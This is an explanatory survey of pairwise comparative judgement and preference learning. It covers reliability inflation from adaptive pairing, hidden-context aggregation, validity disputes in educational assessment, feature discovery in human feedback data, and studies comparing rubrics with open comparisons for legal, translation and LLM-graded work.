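Suppose annotators decide every comparison by tossing a coin, and one essay happens to win its first four. With random pairing, it is then compared with ordinary essays, loses about half the time, and its score falls back towards the average. With adaptive pairing, it is compared with other essays that have also been lucky. It still loses about half the time, but that is the expected result for a highly rated essay against highly rated opponents, so its score stays high. Unlucky essays get stuck at the bottom in the same way. The scores spread out, the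 formula counts the spread as real differences in quality, and lucky essays are rarely compared with unlucky ones, so the mistake is rarely corrected.

Hamilton and Tawn report that one large platform, Digital Assess, made its pairing less adaptive because of concerns about inflated reliability. They regard this as a loss, because adaptive pairing gets more information from each judgement and the inflation comes from how researchers estimate the scores. They propose a bootstrap correction, which uses simulated repeats of the assessment to estimate and remove the bias. In their simulations, this removed most of it.

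A researcher can also run the pairing software on random judgements before using it with people. If these give an SSR of 0.8, an SSR of 0.85 from real annotators is weak evidence that they share a criterion. A better check is to have a second group of annotators judge the same items separately and correlate the two sets of scores. This doesn't depend on the SSR formula, but scores from two groups drawn from the same population can correlate even if that population is divided over the criterion.

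### When groups have different criteria

Suppose annotators compare three explanations of a derivative. A is correct but dense, B is clear and roughly correct, and C is easy to read but wrong. Sixty percent of annotators care most about correctness and rank the explanations A, B, C. The other 40% care most about readability and rank them B, C, A. Every annotator is careful and perfectly consistent.

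| Explanation | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A wins a majority against both B and C. But B has the highest average win rate, and the Bradley-Terry model ranks items by their wins if annotators see every pair equally often. So the model puts B first, with scores of about 0.62 for B, 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C. Under these scores, A should beat B 42% of the time, but 60% of annotators choose A.

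Neither the split-half correlation nor the SSR would reveal the problem. Each random half of a large group contains about 60% of one type of annotator and 40% of the other, so the scores from both halves put B first. With enough answers the correlation would be almost perfect, even though the scores give the ranking B, A, C, which no annotator holds.

A researcher who wants an explanation that few people dislike should probably still pick B, because every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. But it would be wrong to report that people think B is better than A, since most think the opposite. The result also depends on C. If the researcher removes C, A comes first, even though no annotator has changed their mind about A or B.

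Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*: when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks items by their Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's inputs, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they use. Borda count is a voting rule that, for pairwise data, ranks each item by its average chance of beating the alternatives. A researcher who fits one score to a divided group therefore combines the group's judgements by this rule, usually without meaning to.

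Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators, like voters, can manipulate the Borda count. In the example, the 60% who favour A could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would then fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would come first with 0.6. Paid strangers comparing ConceptNet paths have little reason to do this, but students who judge each other's work have more, as do users who want a chatbot to share their views.

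Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each item instead of one number. An item that everyone finds mediocre gets a narrow distribution around a middling score, while one that people either love or hate gets a wide one. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had compared chatbot replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The method detected that the combined data contained hidden context. When they judged replies by the lower end of the distribution, the reward model was less likely to favour harmful replies to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

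A researcher can see from a wide distribution that an item is contested, but not who disagrees or why. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* continues this line of work by giving each item an average and a spread.

Later papers have examined both the voting rule and the use of a single score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show that when scores are weighted sums of an item's features, a Bradley-Terry fit can rank one item above another even if every annotator prefers the second. The model has too few weights to match every preference, so the best overall fit may reverse a unanimous one.

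In *Rendering transparency to ranking in educational assessment via Bayesian comparative judgement*, Gray, Lindsay and colleagues (2026) favour modelling each pair directly. Their method estimates how far assessors agree on a given pair and flags the pairs they disagree on, so that a chief assessor can step in. This is useful for an exam board, which has to give every student one grade. But the chief assessor's criterion then decides the contested cases, and if nobody has written that criterion down, it is still undefined.

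In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe a model that infers what kind of preferences a person has from several of their choices, then scores items for that kind of person. Zhou and colleagues collected 60 ordinary answers in each questionnaire, so someone could look for groups in data like this without paying for new judgements. If two clear groups emerged, each could have its own naturalness score, and a researcher who needed a single filter for ConceptNet would have to decide openly how much weight to give each.

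## Finding out what the score captures

Agreement among annotators doesn't show whether their scores measure the construct, a feature that usually accompanies it, or a mixture of the two. If the students who understand derivatives best also write most neatly, a score for neatness will rank their answers almost correctly. But it will fail on a class of students who write neatly and don't understand derivatives. The same doubt applies to the ConceptNet scores. Annotators may have preferred paths whose steps made sense or paths made of familiar words, and the two may well occur together in a random sample.

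### Comparing the scores with other measures

A score for understanding should rise and fall with other measures of understanding. Bisson and colleagues tested this on three topics: derivatives, p-values (which researchers use to judge whether a result could be due to chance) and the use of letters in algebra. Undergraduates explained p-values, and pupils aged 11 and 12 explained the algebra topic. The students also took an existing test of their topic. The psychologists who judged the p-value answers had to get at least nine of 13 questions right on the p-value test.

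| Topic | Answers | Judges | Correlation between halves of the judges | Correlation with the existing test | Correlation with grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-values | 20 | 10 psychology PhD students | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Derivatives | 40 | 30 mathematics PhD students | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Letters in algebra | 46 | 10 mathematics PhD students | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Random error in either measure weakens the observed correlation between them. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The p-value test had a reliability of only 0.54, so the corrected figure is 0.457 / √(0.745 × 0.539), or 0.72. But if understanding and neatness were unrelated, a score made of equal parts of each would still correlate at 0.71 with a perfect test of understanding. With 20 students, the uncorrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere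 from 0.02 to 0.75.

For derivatives, the same correction raises the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.16, so random error in the calculus test doesn't fully explain why it is so low. It may be low by chance, since a sample of 40 leaves a margin of error of about 0.3, or the test may measure something else. Bisson and colleagues gave the full version of the test to 79 other students, and its items again barely correlated with one another. Yet total scores correlated at 0.44 with course marks. Bisson and colleagues count a correlation with course marks as evidence for the comparative scores, so by the same standard this result is evidence for the calculus test.

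Agreement with grades is weak evidence of what a score captures, because able, literate, hard-working students tend to do well at everything. A score for good prose would therefore correlate with mathematics grades too. Researchers also test for divergent validity, which means checking that a score doesn't follow measures of other things.

Jones and Inglis (2023) review several such checks in *The validity of comparative judgement*. Numeracy tests predicted the comparative scores of mathematical explanations among secondary pupils, but tests of written communication did not. Both did among primary pupils. The primary pupils came from a trial reported by Jones, Bisson and colleagues (2019) in *Measuring conceptual understanding in randomised controlled trials*, in which 188 children learned algebra with one of two software packages. The comparative scores and a standard algebra test favoured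 the same package. Random assignment should have spread the good writers evenly between the packages, so a score that partly measures writing can still identify the better one. But using the same score to mark individual children would be unfair to weak writers.

The amount written may also influence the scores. Bisson and colleagues estimated it from the file size of each scanned answer and found correlations with the scores of 0.28, 0.13 and 0.15. None was statistically significant, but there were too few answers to rule out a moderate effect. Jones (2024), in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, cites a later study in which the quantity written did predict scores, as did the use of numbers and graphics. This doesn't prove that the judges were biased, because a longer explanation may show more understanding.

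### Watching and asking the annotators

A more direct approach is to study how annotators decide. *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?* (Leech and Chambers, 2022) describes ten examiners who thought aloud for 30 to 40 minutes each while ranking physical education exam scripts. Their task was less open than a bare "which is better?", since they ranked packs of four scripts from two different years and had the mark schemes to hand, though they were told not to use them to re-mark the scripts.

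Three examiners re-marked the scripts anyway and added up the marks. One examiner ranked the scripts purely by marks, without comparing them with each other. Only one skimmed the scripts and judged by overall impression, and most of the others mixed the two approaches.

*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022) analysed the rankings from the same exercise and found that scores for the 2018 scripts correlated at 0.92 with their original marks. Because some of the judges were marking, part of that agreement was inevitable, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be that overall judgement and marking capture the same quality.

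Leech and Chambers also surveyed 108 judges across several subjects. In explaining how they decided, half of the physical education judges first mentioned the number of correct answers, or something equivalent. Geography judges mentioned clear structure, supporting evidence and the use of geographical terms. Judges of the same paper often named different things. Many had also seen pairs in which each script was better in a different way, such as one with better reading answers and one with better writing. Because judges choose between whole scripts, each has to decide which skill matters more.

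Other researchers have asked judges to explain each choice just after making it. Chambers and Cunningham describe a study in which teachers comparing geography essays explained their choices in the language of the official mark schemes, which they knew from their work. Experienced annotators may therefore apply a rubric they already know even when the researcher supplies none. In a study of academic writing, the judges' explanations together covered the whole construct, but some judges covered more of it than others.

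Annotators may not know why they chose an item, or may keep quiet about reasons they think are improper. Two of the physical education examiners said they had tried to ignore handwriting, but their accounts don't show whether they succeeded. Being observed may also have made the examiners more thorough than usual.

### The dispute over validity

Advocates of comparative judgement often justify it by claiming that people are better at comparing than at rating, and that the pooled opinion of experts is inherently valid. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) criticise both claims in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*. Jones and Inglis replied in 2023, and Jones replied again in 2024.

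Advocates of pairwise comparison usually cite Thurstone and the later psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that all judgements are comparisons, to show that people compare better than they rate. Kelly and colleagues point out that Laming called these comparisons "little better than ordinal" and wanted exams to contain only questions that could be marked objectively. Thurstone worked with things that people can take in almost at once, such as handwriting samples. Someone comparing two long essays has to remember one while reading the other, and may fall back on the private standard that comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

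Jones answers with an experiment in which secondary pupils assessed one another's work. The average correlation between raters was −0.02 when the pupils rated the work, while the average reliability was 0.86 when they compared pieces of work. The difference is huge, but it concerns consistency rather than accuracy. Part of it may also come from pooling many comparisons per piece, unless the ratings pooled as many opinions. The experiment also provides little evidence about trained examiners with a mark scheme. It therefore supports only a narrower claim, that untrained people can be far more consistent when they compare than when they rate. Even this advantage depends on annotators actually comparing, and one of the physical education examiners never did.

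The claim about experts matters more when nobody has defined the criterion. Pollitt once asked whether there could be better evidence of validity than agreement among many judges. Kelly and colleagues call this the "intrinsic validity" argument. Jones and Inglis deny ever holding it, and ask why they would have run validation studies if they had. They agree that it would be a poor basis for reforming exams. The charge has some basis, though, because both men co-authored the 2016 paper by Bisson and colleagues, which states that expert practitioners' perceptions define a concept.

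Kelly and colleagues object that researchers rarely say who counts as an expert. Pollitt suggested that any interested person could judge, and that the researcher might then leave out the judgements of "misfits", whose choices fit the overall scores badly. This comes close to defining an expert as someone who agrees with everyone else. Jones concedes that researchers should be clearer about expertise, although many studies do specify their judges, for example as mathematics PhD students. He also accepts that removing misfits is hard to justify, because if validity comes from pooling expert views, a researcher can't discard an expert for having a different view. Jones would remove only judges who rushed or acted in bad faith.

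Another objection is that non-experts sometimes produce scores very similar to experts', as untrained pupils aged 12 to 15 did in one study. Jones replies that researchers usually collect many more judgements from pupils, which makes the pupils' scores more reliable, and that people who know little mathematics agree less with the experts.

Supporters and critics of the method can each explain either result. If pupils agree with experts, pupils may recognise real quality, or experts may be responding to surface features that any pupil can see. If they disagree, the experts may have special insight or just different tastes. To learn much from the correlation, a researcher would have to say beforehand what value would count against the method.

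In a study by McMahon and Jones, which Kelly and colleagues cite, students and teachers compared pieces of work that showed understanding of a chemistry experiment. The students prioritized factual recall and the teachers prioritized scientific explanation, yet both groups produced reliable scores (0.89 for students and 0.87 for teachers). Agreement within a group therefore can't define quality, because two groups can each agree on something different. Most people would side with the teachers, but probably because they already think explanation matters more than recall, a criterion that didn't come from the comparisons.

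Kelly and colleagues also ask how an exam board could justify a grade to a student who appeals. Pollitt answers that the board has a record of every comparison and can collect more. Extra comparisons make the score more precise, but they don't show that the judges had acceptable reasons.

Neither side now defends intrinsic validity. Jones and Inglis instead claim that comparative scores have often proved valid when researchers checked them. The evidence is reasonable for secondary school and university mathematics, although advocates gathered most of it, as Jones, himself an advocate, acknowledges. He also argues, for mathematics specifically, that exam designers avoid questions that need long, open answers because examiners struggle to mark these consistently with a rubric. Comparison would let designers use such questions, which could make the exam a better test of mathematics. None of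 this evidence automatically carries over to something like the naturalness of a path, which has no established test to compare the scores with.

### Recovering features from the choices

Without an outside measure, researchers can look for clues in the choices themselves. Jones and Inglis describe studies in which researchers coded the features of students' answers by hand and calculated which ones predicted high scores. In one, mathematicians favoured definitions of proof that matched those of philosophers of mathematics.

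Researchers who study language models have much larger sets of choices, and until recently they tested features they had picked in advance. Hosking and others, for example, found that annotators sometimes favour an assertive answer over a truthful one. Sharma and others studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With this approach, researchers find only the features they thought to test.

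*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the features instead. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, or "constitution", and a language model judges answers by it. Findeis and colleagues reverse this process by starting from the judgements and inferring the principles.

1. A language model reads each pair of answers, along with the annotator's choice, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
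2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. For each pair it picks an answer or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to predict the annotators' choices. It ranks the rest by the number of correct picks minus the number of incorrect ones, and the top few become the constitution.

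To test a constitution, the researchers give it to a language model and count how often the model's choices on new pairs match people's. On a set of human judgements from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for language models, the model matched people about as often with a constitution as when it was just asked which answer was better. That result proves little, because a model trained on human preferences could match people's choices without using the principles.

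Findeis and colleagues reversed all the human choices and repeated the test. Without a constitution, the model agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices, and so with about 73% of the originals. With a constitution based on 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed choices. It must have been using the principles, because its own preferences favoured the original choices. But 66% is lower than 73%, so the written principles captured less than the model's own unstated sense of "best", although a model may also follow rules less reliably when they contradict its training.

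Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a constitution leaves things out and that a different one might explain the same choices. By default, the program also drops any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, which could easily exclude a rule about dangerous requests, even if annotators feel strongly about it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the differences between the two answers. They convert each answer into an embedding and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses a list of numbers using a few features at a time, then learns 32 features that describe these differences. On average, about four are active for any pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, and another checks the description on 300 other pairs. Lastly,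 the researchers estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

probability that answer A wins = σ(α + βz + γl),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), z is the strength of the feature and l is the difference in word count. The length term is there because many annotators prefer longer answers, and a feature might look popular only because long answers tend to have it. If β is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.5, which turns an even chance into 60%.

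Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results, with the change in win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
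| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

HH-RLHF annotators tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena users tended to vote against refusals. Reddit users liked slang, and PRISM annotators liked formality. "Better" means different things in these datasets, so a developer who mixes them is training on an average of several criteria.

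The features predict choices fairly well, averaging 0.672 against 0.766 for a full reward model. These scores are the chance that a model gives answer A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers calculate that the features capture about 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and nobody has yet described the rest in words.

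Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the method didn't use these explanations. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Choices can reveal a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. If the two answers in every pair are equally religious, the choices can't show whether people prefer religious or secular answers. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations about values, but their answers differed in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they refused. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", so its answers differed more in content. A researcher can check how the answers differ before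 paying for judgements, because the first two steps of the method use only the answers.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, also from 2025, uses a similar network inside a reward model and sorts the features by whether they rise or fall with human preference. This helps explain what the reward model responds to, which isn't necessarily what the annotators responded to.

### Testing whether a feature causes the choice

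The 34-point drop may have occurred because Community Alignment's annotators rejected answers that strayed from the question, not because they dislike sustainability. The language model had to produce answers with different values, so it may have forced sustainability into answers to people who had asked about something else. In the same dataset, direct and on-topic answers had a win rate 36 points higher, and the regression adjusts for length but not for relevance. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their features affect people's choices.

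A feature can predict annotators' choices without influencing them. Suppose annotators see 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct answer is the more confidently worded one in 80 pairs. If they judge only by correctness, they will choose the more confident answer 80% of the time. A regression on confidence alone would show a strong preference for confidence. Adding correctness to the regression would remove this effect, but someone would first have to measure correctness.

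Correlations between features can also hide a real preference. If annotators like confidence, but the confident answers in this set are more often wrong, the two effects may cancel out and confidence will seem not to matter.

Editing the items avoids this problem. The researcher makes two versions of an item that differ in one feature and checks whether the difference changes the result. Chambers and Cunningham included such an experiment in the physical education exercise. They chose 40 of the 2019 scripts, ten for each of four features that should not affect the marks. Volunteers copied the scripts by hand. For three of the features, the same volunteer wrote a faithful copy and an edited one, so the handwriting stayed the same. For the fourth feature, handwriting, the volunteer's copy only had to be easier to read than the original. Each examiner saw one version of each script and did not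 know about the edits.

| Edit | Examiners who mentioned the feature while thinking aloud | Average change in score | Margin of error | Approximate equivalent in marks (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed crossings-out and stray text | 5 of 10 | +0.19 | ±1.5 | +1 |
| Made handwriting easier to read | 6 of 10 | +0.93 | ±0.95 | +5 |
| Corrected spelling, punctuation and grammar | 4 of 10 | +0.25 | ±0.7 | +1 |
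| Replaced wrong answers with blanks | 7 of 10 | −1.04 | ±0.9 | −5 |

A blank and a wrong answer both earn zero marks, but scripts with blanks scored about 1.04 logits lower than otherwise identical scripts with wrong answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the script with wrong answers would therefore win 74% of such comparisons. An earlier experiment by Bramley also found that blanks lowered scores, by about two marks, although that result could have been chance. The handwriting effect falls just short of statistical significance.

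Half of the examiners commented on crossings-out and other untidiness, but tidying the scripts made little difference on average. The features people mention are evidently a poor guide to what affects their choices. Chambers and Cunningham conclude that untidiness did not unduly influence the examiners, but ten scripts are too few to show this. The margin of error is wide enough to allow an effect larger than the one for handwriting. Their conclusion about spelling and grammar is better supported, because the margin is narrower and Bramley also found little effect in an experiment.

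The same method would work for answers from a language model. A researcher could remove the headings and lists but keep the words, to find out whether people like the formatting itself or the kind of answer that tends to have it. Other features are harder to isolate. Removing the hedges from an answer, for example, also shortens it and changes what it claims.

The researcher also has to decide how to show the two versions. If annotators see them side by side, the edit is the only difference, and they may use it to break the tie even if they'd normally ignore it. Chambers and Cunningham avoided this by having examiners rank each version against other scripts. Differences between the scripts add noise, though, so the experiment needs many more judgements.

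Even a well-designed edit shows only that a feature affects choices, not whether it should. In the physical education exam, the mark scheme gives no credit for either a blank or a wrong answer, so the researchers could call any difference in how the two were judged a bias. For the ConceptNet paths, a researcher could replace a familiar word with a rare synonym and see whether people like the path less. If they did, the researcher would still have to decide whether familiarity is part of being natural, because the criterion was left undefined.

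## Comparing undefined judgements with criteria written in advance

A fair test of whether open comparisons or rubrics measure quality better needs a standard that comes from neither method, because each method is itself a definition of quality. If lawyers rank three memos one way by overall preference and another way by adding up points, a researcher cannot use either ranking to show that the other is wrong.

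Agreement between annotators can't serve as that standard. Real-world outcomes are sometimes available but often mislead. A researcher could ask lawyers which of two briefs won its case, but a strong brief may lose because the facts were bad. A researcher could also deliberately produce items at several levels of quality and see which method recovers the order. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with legal work in *JudgmentBench*.

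### Thirty legal tasks at three levels of quality

The tasks came from a collection that the legal AI company Harvey compiled to represent work at large law firms. One task is to write counterarguments to a brief, and another is to write a checklist for closing a share purchase. Legal experts had written a separate rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Responses earn points for content, structure and style, and lose them for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material.

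Yang and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write the answers. Each prompt set a single level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. As a check, a second model, GPT-5.4, compared answers from neighbouring levels and picked the higher-level one a little over two-thirds of the time. Other ways of varying quality raised this rate to as much as 90%, but the researchers wanted differences that were not too easy to spot.

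Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared all three pairs. Each lawyer switched methods from one task to the next and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements.

The general instructions for the comparisons do not define what makes one answer better. Lawyers could not choose a tie and were told to go with their "slight preference" even if it felt like a coin toss. The criterion was not completely open, though, because the same lawyers scored other tasks against rubrics between comparisons and may have carried over some of those criteria.

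| Result | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per comparison or score | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For rubrics, the higher-level answer "wins" if it gets more points, and a tie counts as half a win.

### Why one gap looks so much larger than the other

The correlations make comparison look almost perfect and rubrics almost useless, but the win rates differ by less than 13 percentage points. Most of this discrepancy arises because Yang and colleagues combined about 17 lawyers' judgements on each task into one ranking of the three levels before calculating the correlation, whereas the win rate is based on single judgements.

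If each of 17 lawyers independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. The actual results were similar. The pooled comparisons put any two levels in the right order for 83% to 97% of tasks, and the average rubric scores did so for 53% to 60%.

Guessing gives a correlation of 0 but a win rate of 50%, so the two measures also have different baselines. Rescaling the win rates so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect gives 0.34 and 0.08.

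The correlation is the relevant figure for someone who can pool many opinions, for example to rank language models. A law firm that asks one partner to choose between two memos should expect a figure closer to 66.9%. Adding lawyers would bring the correlation for comparisons closer to 1, provided that most lawyers tend to choose correctly on each pair. With the rubric, collecting more scores would only give a more precise estimate of what the rubric measures, which may not be what the researcher varied.

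The time saving also depends on the number of items. Three answers form only three pairs, so both methods needed three judgements per set. With 100 answers, a researcher needs 500 comparisons to compare each answer ten times, which is generally enough for reliable scores. At the lawyers' pace, these would take 16 hours, while scoring each answer once against a rubric would take about eight. However, somebody has to write the rubric, and one score per answer may well be less reliable than ten comparisons.

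### When the weaker answer is longer

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the higher-level answer was the longer one. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. A program that always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order far better than the lawyers did, even though word count is not a better guide to legal work than a lawyer's judgement. Agreement with the intended order therefore can't show whether someone is a good judge of quality or just likes long answers.

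The lawyers chose the better answer about as often in the pairs with the smallest differences in length (64.0%) as in those with the largest (65.7%). They might still have been influenced by which answer was longer, regardless of how much longer it was.

Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, at the same quality setting but with a higher word count. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000, making it about 500 words longer than the excellent answer instead of 500 shorter. Twelve of the lawyers came back and judged 300 such pairs, each based on a pair they had judged before.

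| Levels compared | Judgements | Excellent answer chosen, original pairs | Excellent answer chosen, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

A simple model separates the effect of length from everything else. Let L be the number of percentage points that the excellent answer gains by being longer, and Q the number it gains from its other qualities. Then

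original pairs: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

lengths reversed: 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. About two-thirds of the excellent answers' original 20.3-point advantage is associated with length. These estimates are rough, since the margin of error puts Q anywhere from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

The model relies on two assumptions: that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed only length. The second is doubtful, because a language model that has to write twice as many words may well add useful analysis. If that analysis made the weaker answers six points more attractive, 2L would be 20.6, so L would fall to 10.3 and Q would rise to 10.0. If the extra words were padding that made those answers six points less attractive to lawyers, L would be 16.3 and Q only 4.0.

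Lawyers may be biased towards longer answers, mistaking length for thoroughness, perhaps because they don't have time to check. Or length may be part of quality in legal work, because a careful answer needs space to cover exceptions and awkward cases. If so, the lawyers were right to prefer many of the rewritten answers, which had become better than their labels indicated. Padding an answer with repetition would help to separate the two explanations, since only a biased judge should like it more.

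Without the length effect, the excellent answers would win 57.0% of comparisons, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from only 12 lawyers and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. But most of the advantage of comparison in this study may well have come from length.

The results by experience also raise doubts about the intended order. When comparing pairs, lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the higher-level answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. If "excellent" meant better legal work, the most experienced lawyers should recognise it at least as well as the others. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or they may value things that the six qualities leave out.

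### Were the rubrics poor?

The rubrics may have been unsuited to these differences. On about three-quarters of the criteria, answers from different levels got the same number of points. Between excellent and intermediate answers, the excellent one got more points on 14.1% of criteria and fewer on 10.5%. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness, so an answer could show much better judgement and earn hardly any extra points. A rubric based on all six qualities would probably have done better, but it would have had an unfair advantage because the answers were produced using the same list.

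Deducting points for faults can also change which answer wins. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the higher-level answer won only 42.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Better answers earned more points for good features (averaging 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 across the three levels), but they also lost more for faults (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), perhaps because a longer answer has more room for them. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks in which the excellent answer beat the intermediate one from 37% to 83% for GPT-5.4, but made little difference for the human lawyers.

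Yang and colleagues tested eight language models as graders, and all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by using the rubrics. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 89.0% by comparing and 46.5% with the rubrics. These results are weaker evidence for comparison than they look, because the better answer was almost always longer and the graders may have used length as a cue.

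### Comparing and defining are separate choices

In the legal study, lawyers either compared answers without a definition or rated them separately with one. If comparison did better, the reason could be that people find it easier to compare, or that the missing definition let them consider things the rubric left out. The study did not test comparison with a definition or separate rating without one.

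| | Criterion left undefined | Criterion written in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Rate one item | "How good is this memo, from 1 to 7?" | "Score this memo on these 12 points." |
| Compare two items | "Which memo is better?" | "Which memo does better on these 12 points?" |

Separating the effects of format and guidance requires a study that changes only one of them at a time. The hate speech and derivative experiments kept the format fixed and changed only the guidance. This greatly increased agreement in the hate speech experiment but hardly changed the scores in the derivative experiment.

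### Translation: three of the four combinations

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the missing combinations. Professional translators judged machine translations in three ways. In the first, they looked at one translation at a time and marked its errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a standard scheme that sorts errors into types such as accuracy, fluency and style. MQM usually deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. In the second, they used the same scheme but saw two translations of the same text side by side. In the third, they also saw two translations, but instead of marking errors they said only whether the two were about the same or one was better or much better.

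The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement and, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 | baseline |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 | about 20% more |
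| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 | about 60% less |

Using the same written scheme, translators agreed more when they saw two translations together, in both languages. When they stopped using the scheme, agreement fell again, and for English to German almost the whole gain disappeared. Comparing translations and using written criteria therefore each seem to have helped, and agreement was highest when translators did both.

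Song and colleagues also found a likely reason why comparison helps. Two translations of the same text often contain the same mistake. Translators marked such a mistake consistently in 27% of cases for Chinese and 45% for German when they saw the translations separately, and in 68% and 79% when they saw them side by side. Rating one item at a time thus creates false differences, because an annotator notices a mistake on one day and misses it on another.

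Translators could make quick open choices about two or three translations in the time they needed to mark errors in one. Open choice also ranked the translation programs almost the same way as the other methods did. It disagreed with them on only one of ten pairs of programs, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

These translators regularly mark errors with the same scheme, so they probably had its categories in mind even when nobody asked for them. People without that training might agree less. The one-at-a-time judgements date from 2023 and the others from 2024, so practice or other work in between could explain part of the improvement. The study had no outside standard, so it measures how consistent the translators were but not whether they were right.

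### Distracting features

Comparing answers can also give small, irrelevant differences more weight. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models as graders. They wrote 400 requests that each combined a question with three formatting rules, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs. A program could check whether an answer followed the rules, independently of either grading method. The graders had instructions to judge only the formatting, whether they were rating one answer or comparing two, so only the type of judgement changed.

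The researchers took answers that followed every rule and rewrote them to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. The rewritten answers still followed the rules, so the correct verdict was a tie. When the graders rated each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 7, the two versions got the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When the graders compared the two versions, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the instructions allowed ties, and they tended to prefer the rewritten version.

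Graders still rated answers that followed the rules above answers that broke them, even when the worse answer sounded more assertive. Their cruder scale was therefore not too coarse to detect differences, which could otherwise have explained this result. Comparisons became much less accurate in the same situation, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules.

In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues used ordinary chatbot answers. They rewrote the answer that a grader had ranked lower and had the grader judge again. The grader changed its preference in about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of separate ratings. This result is harder to interpret, because nobody checked which answer was better, and a more confident answer can be a better one.

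The graders were four fairly small or mid-sized models from 2024. Newer models may be harder to distract, and people may behave differently, though the lawyers' apparent preference for longer answers looks like the same problem. When two items are similar in the ways that matter, anyone who has to choose will look for some other difference.

### Naturalness of speech, with guidelines

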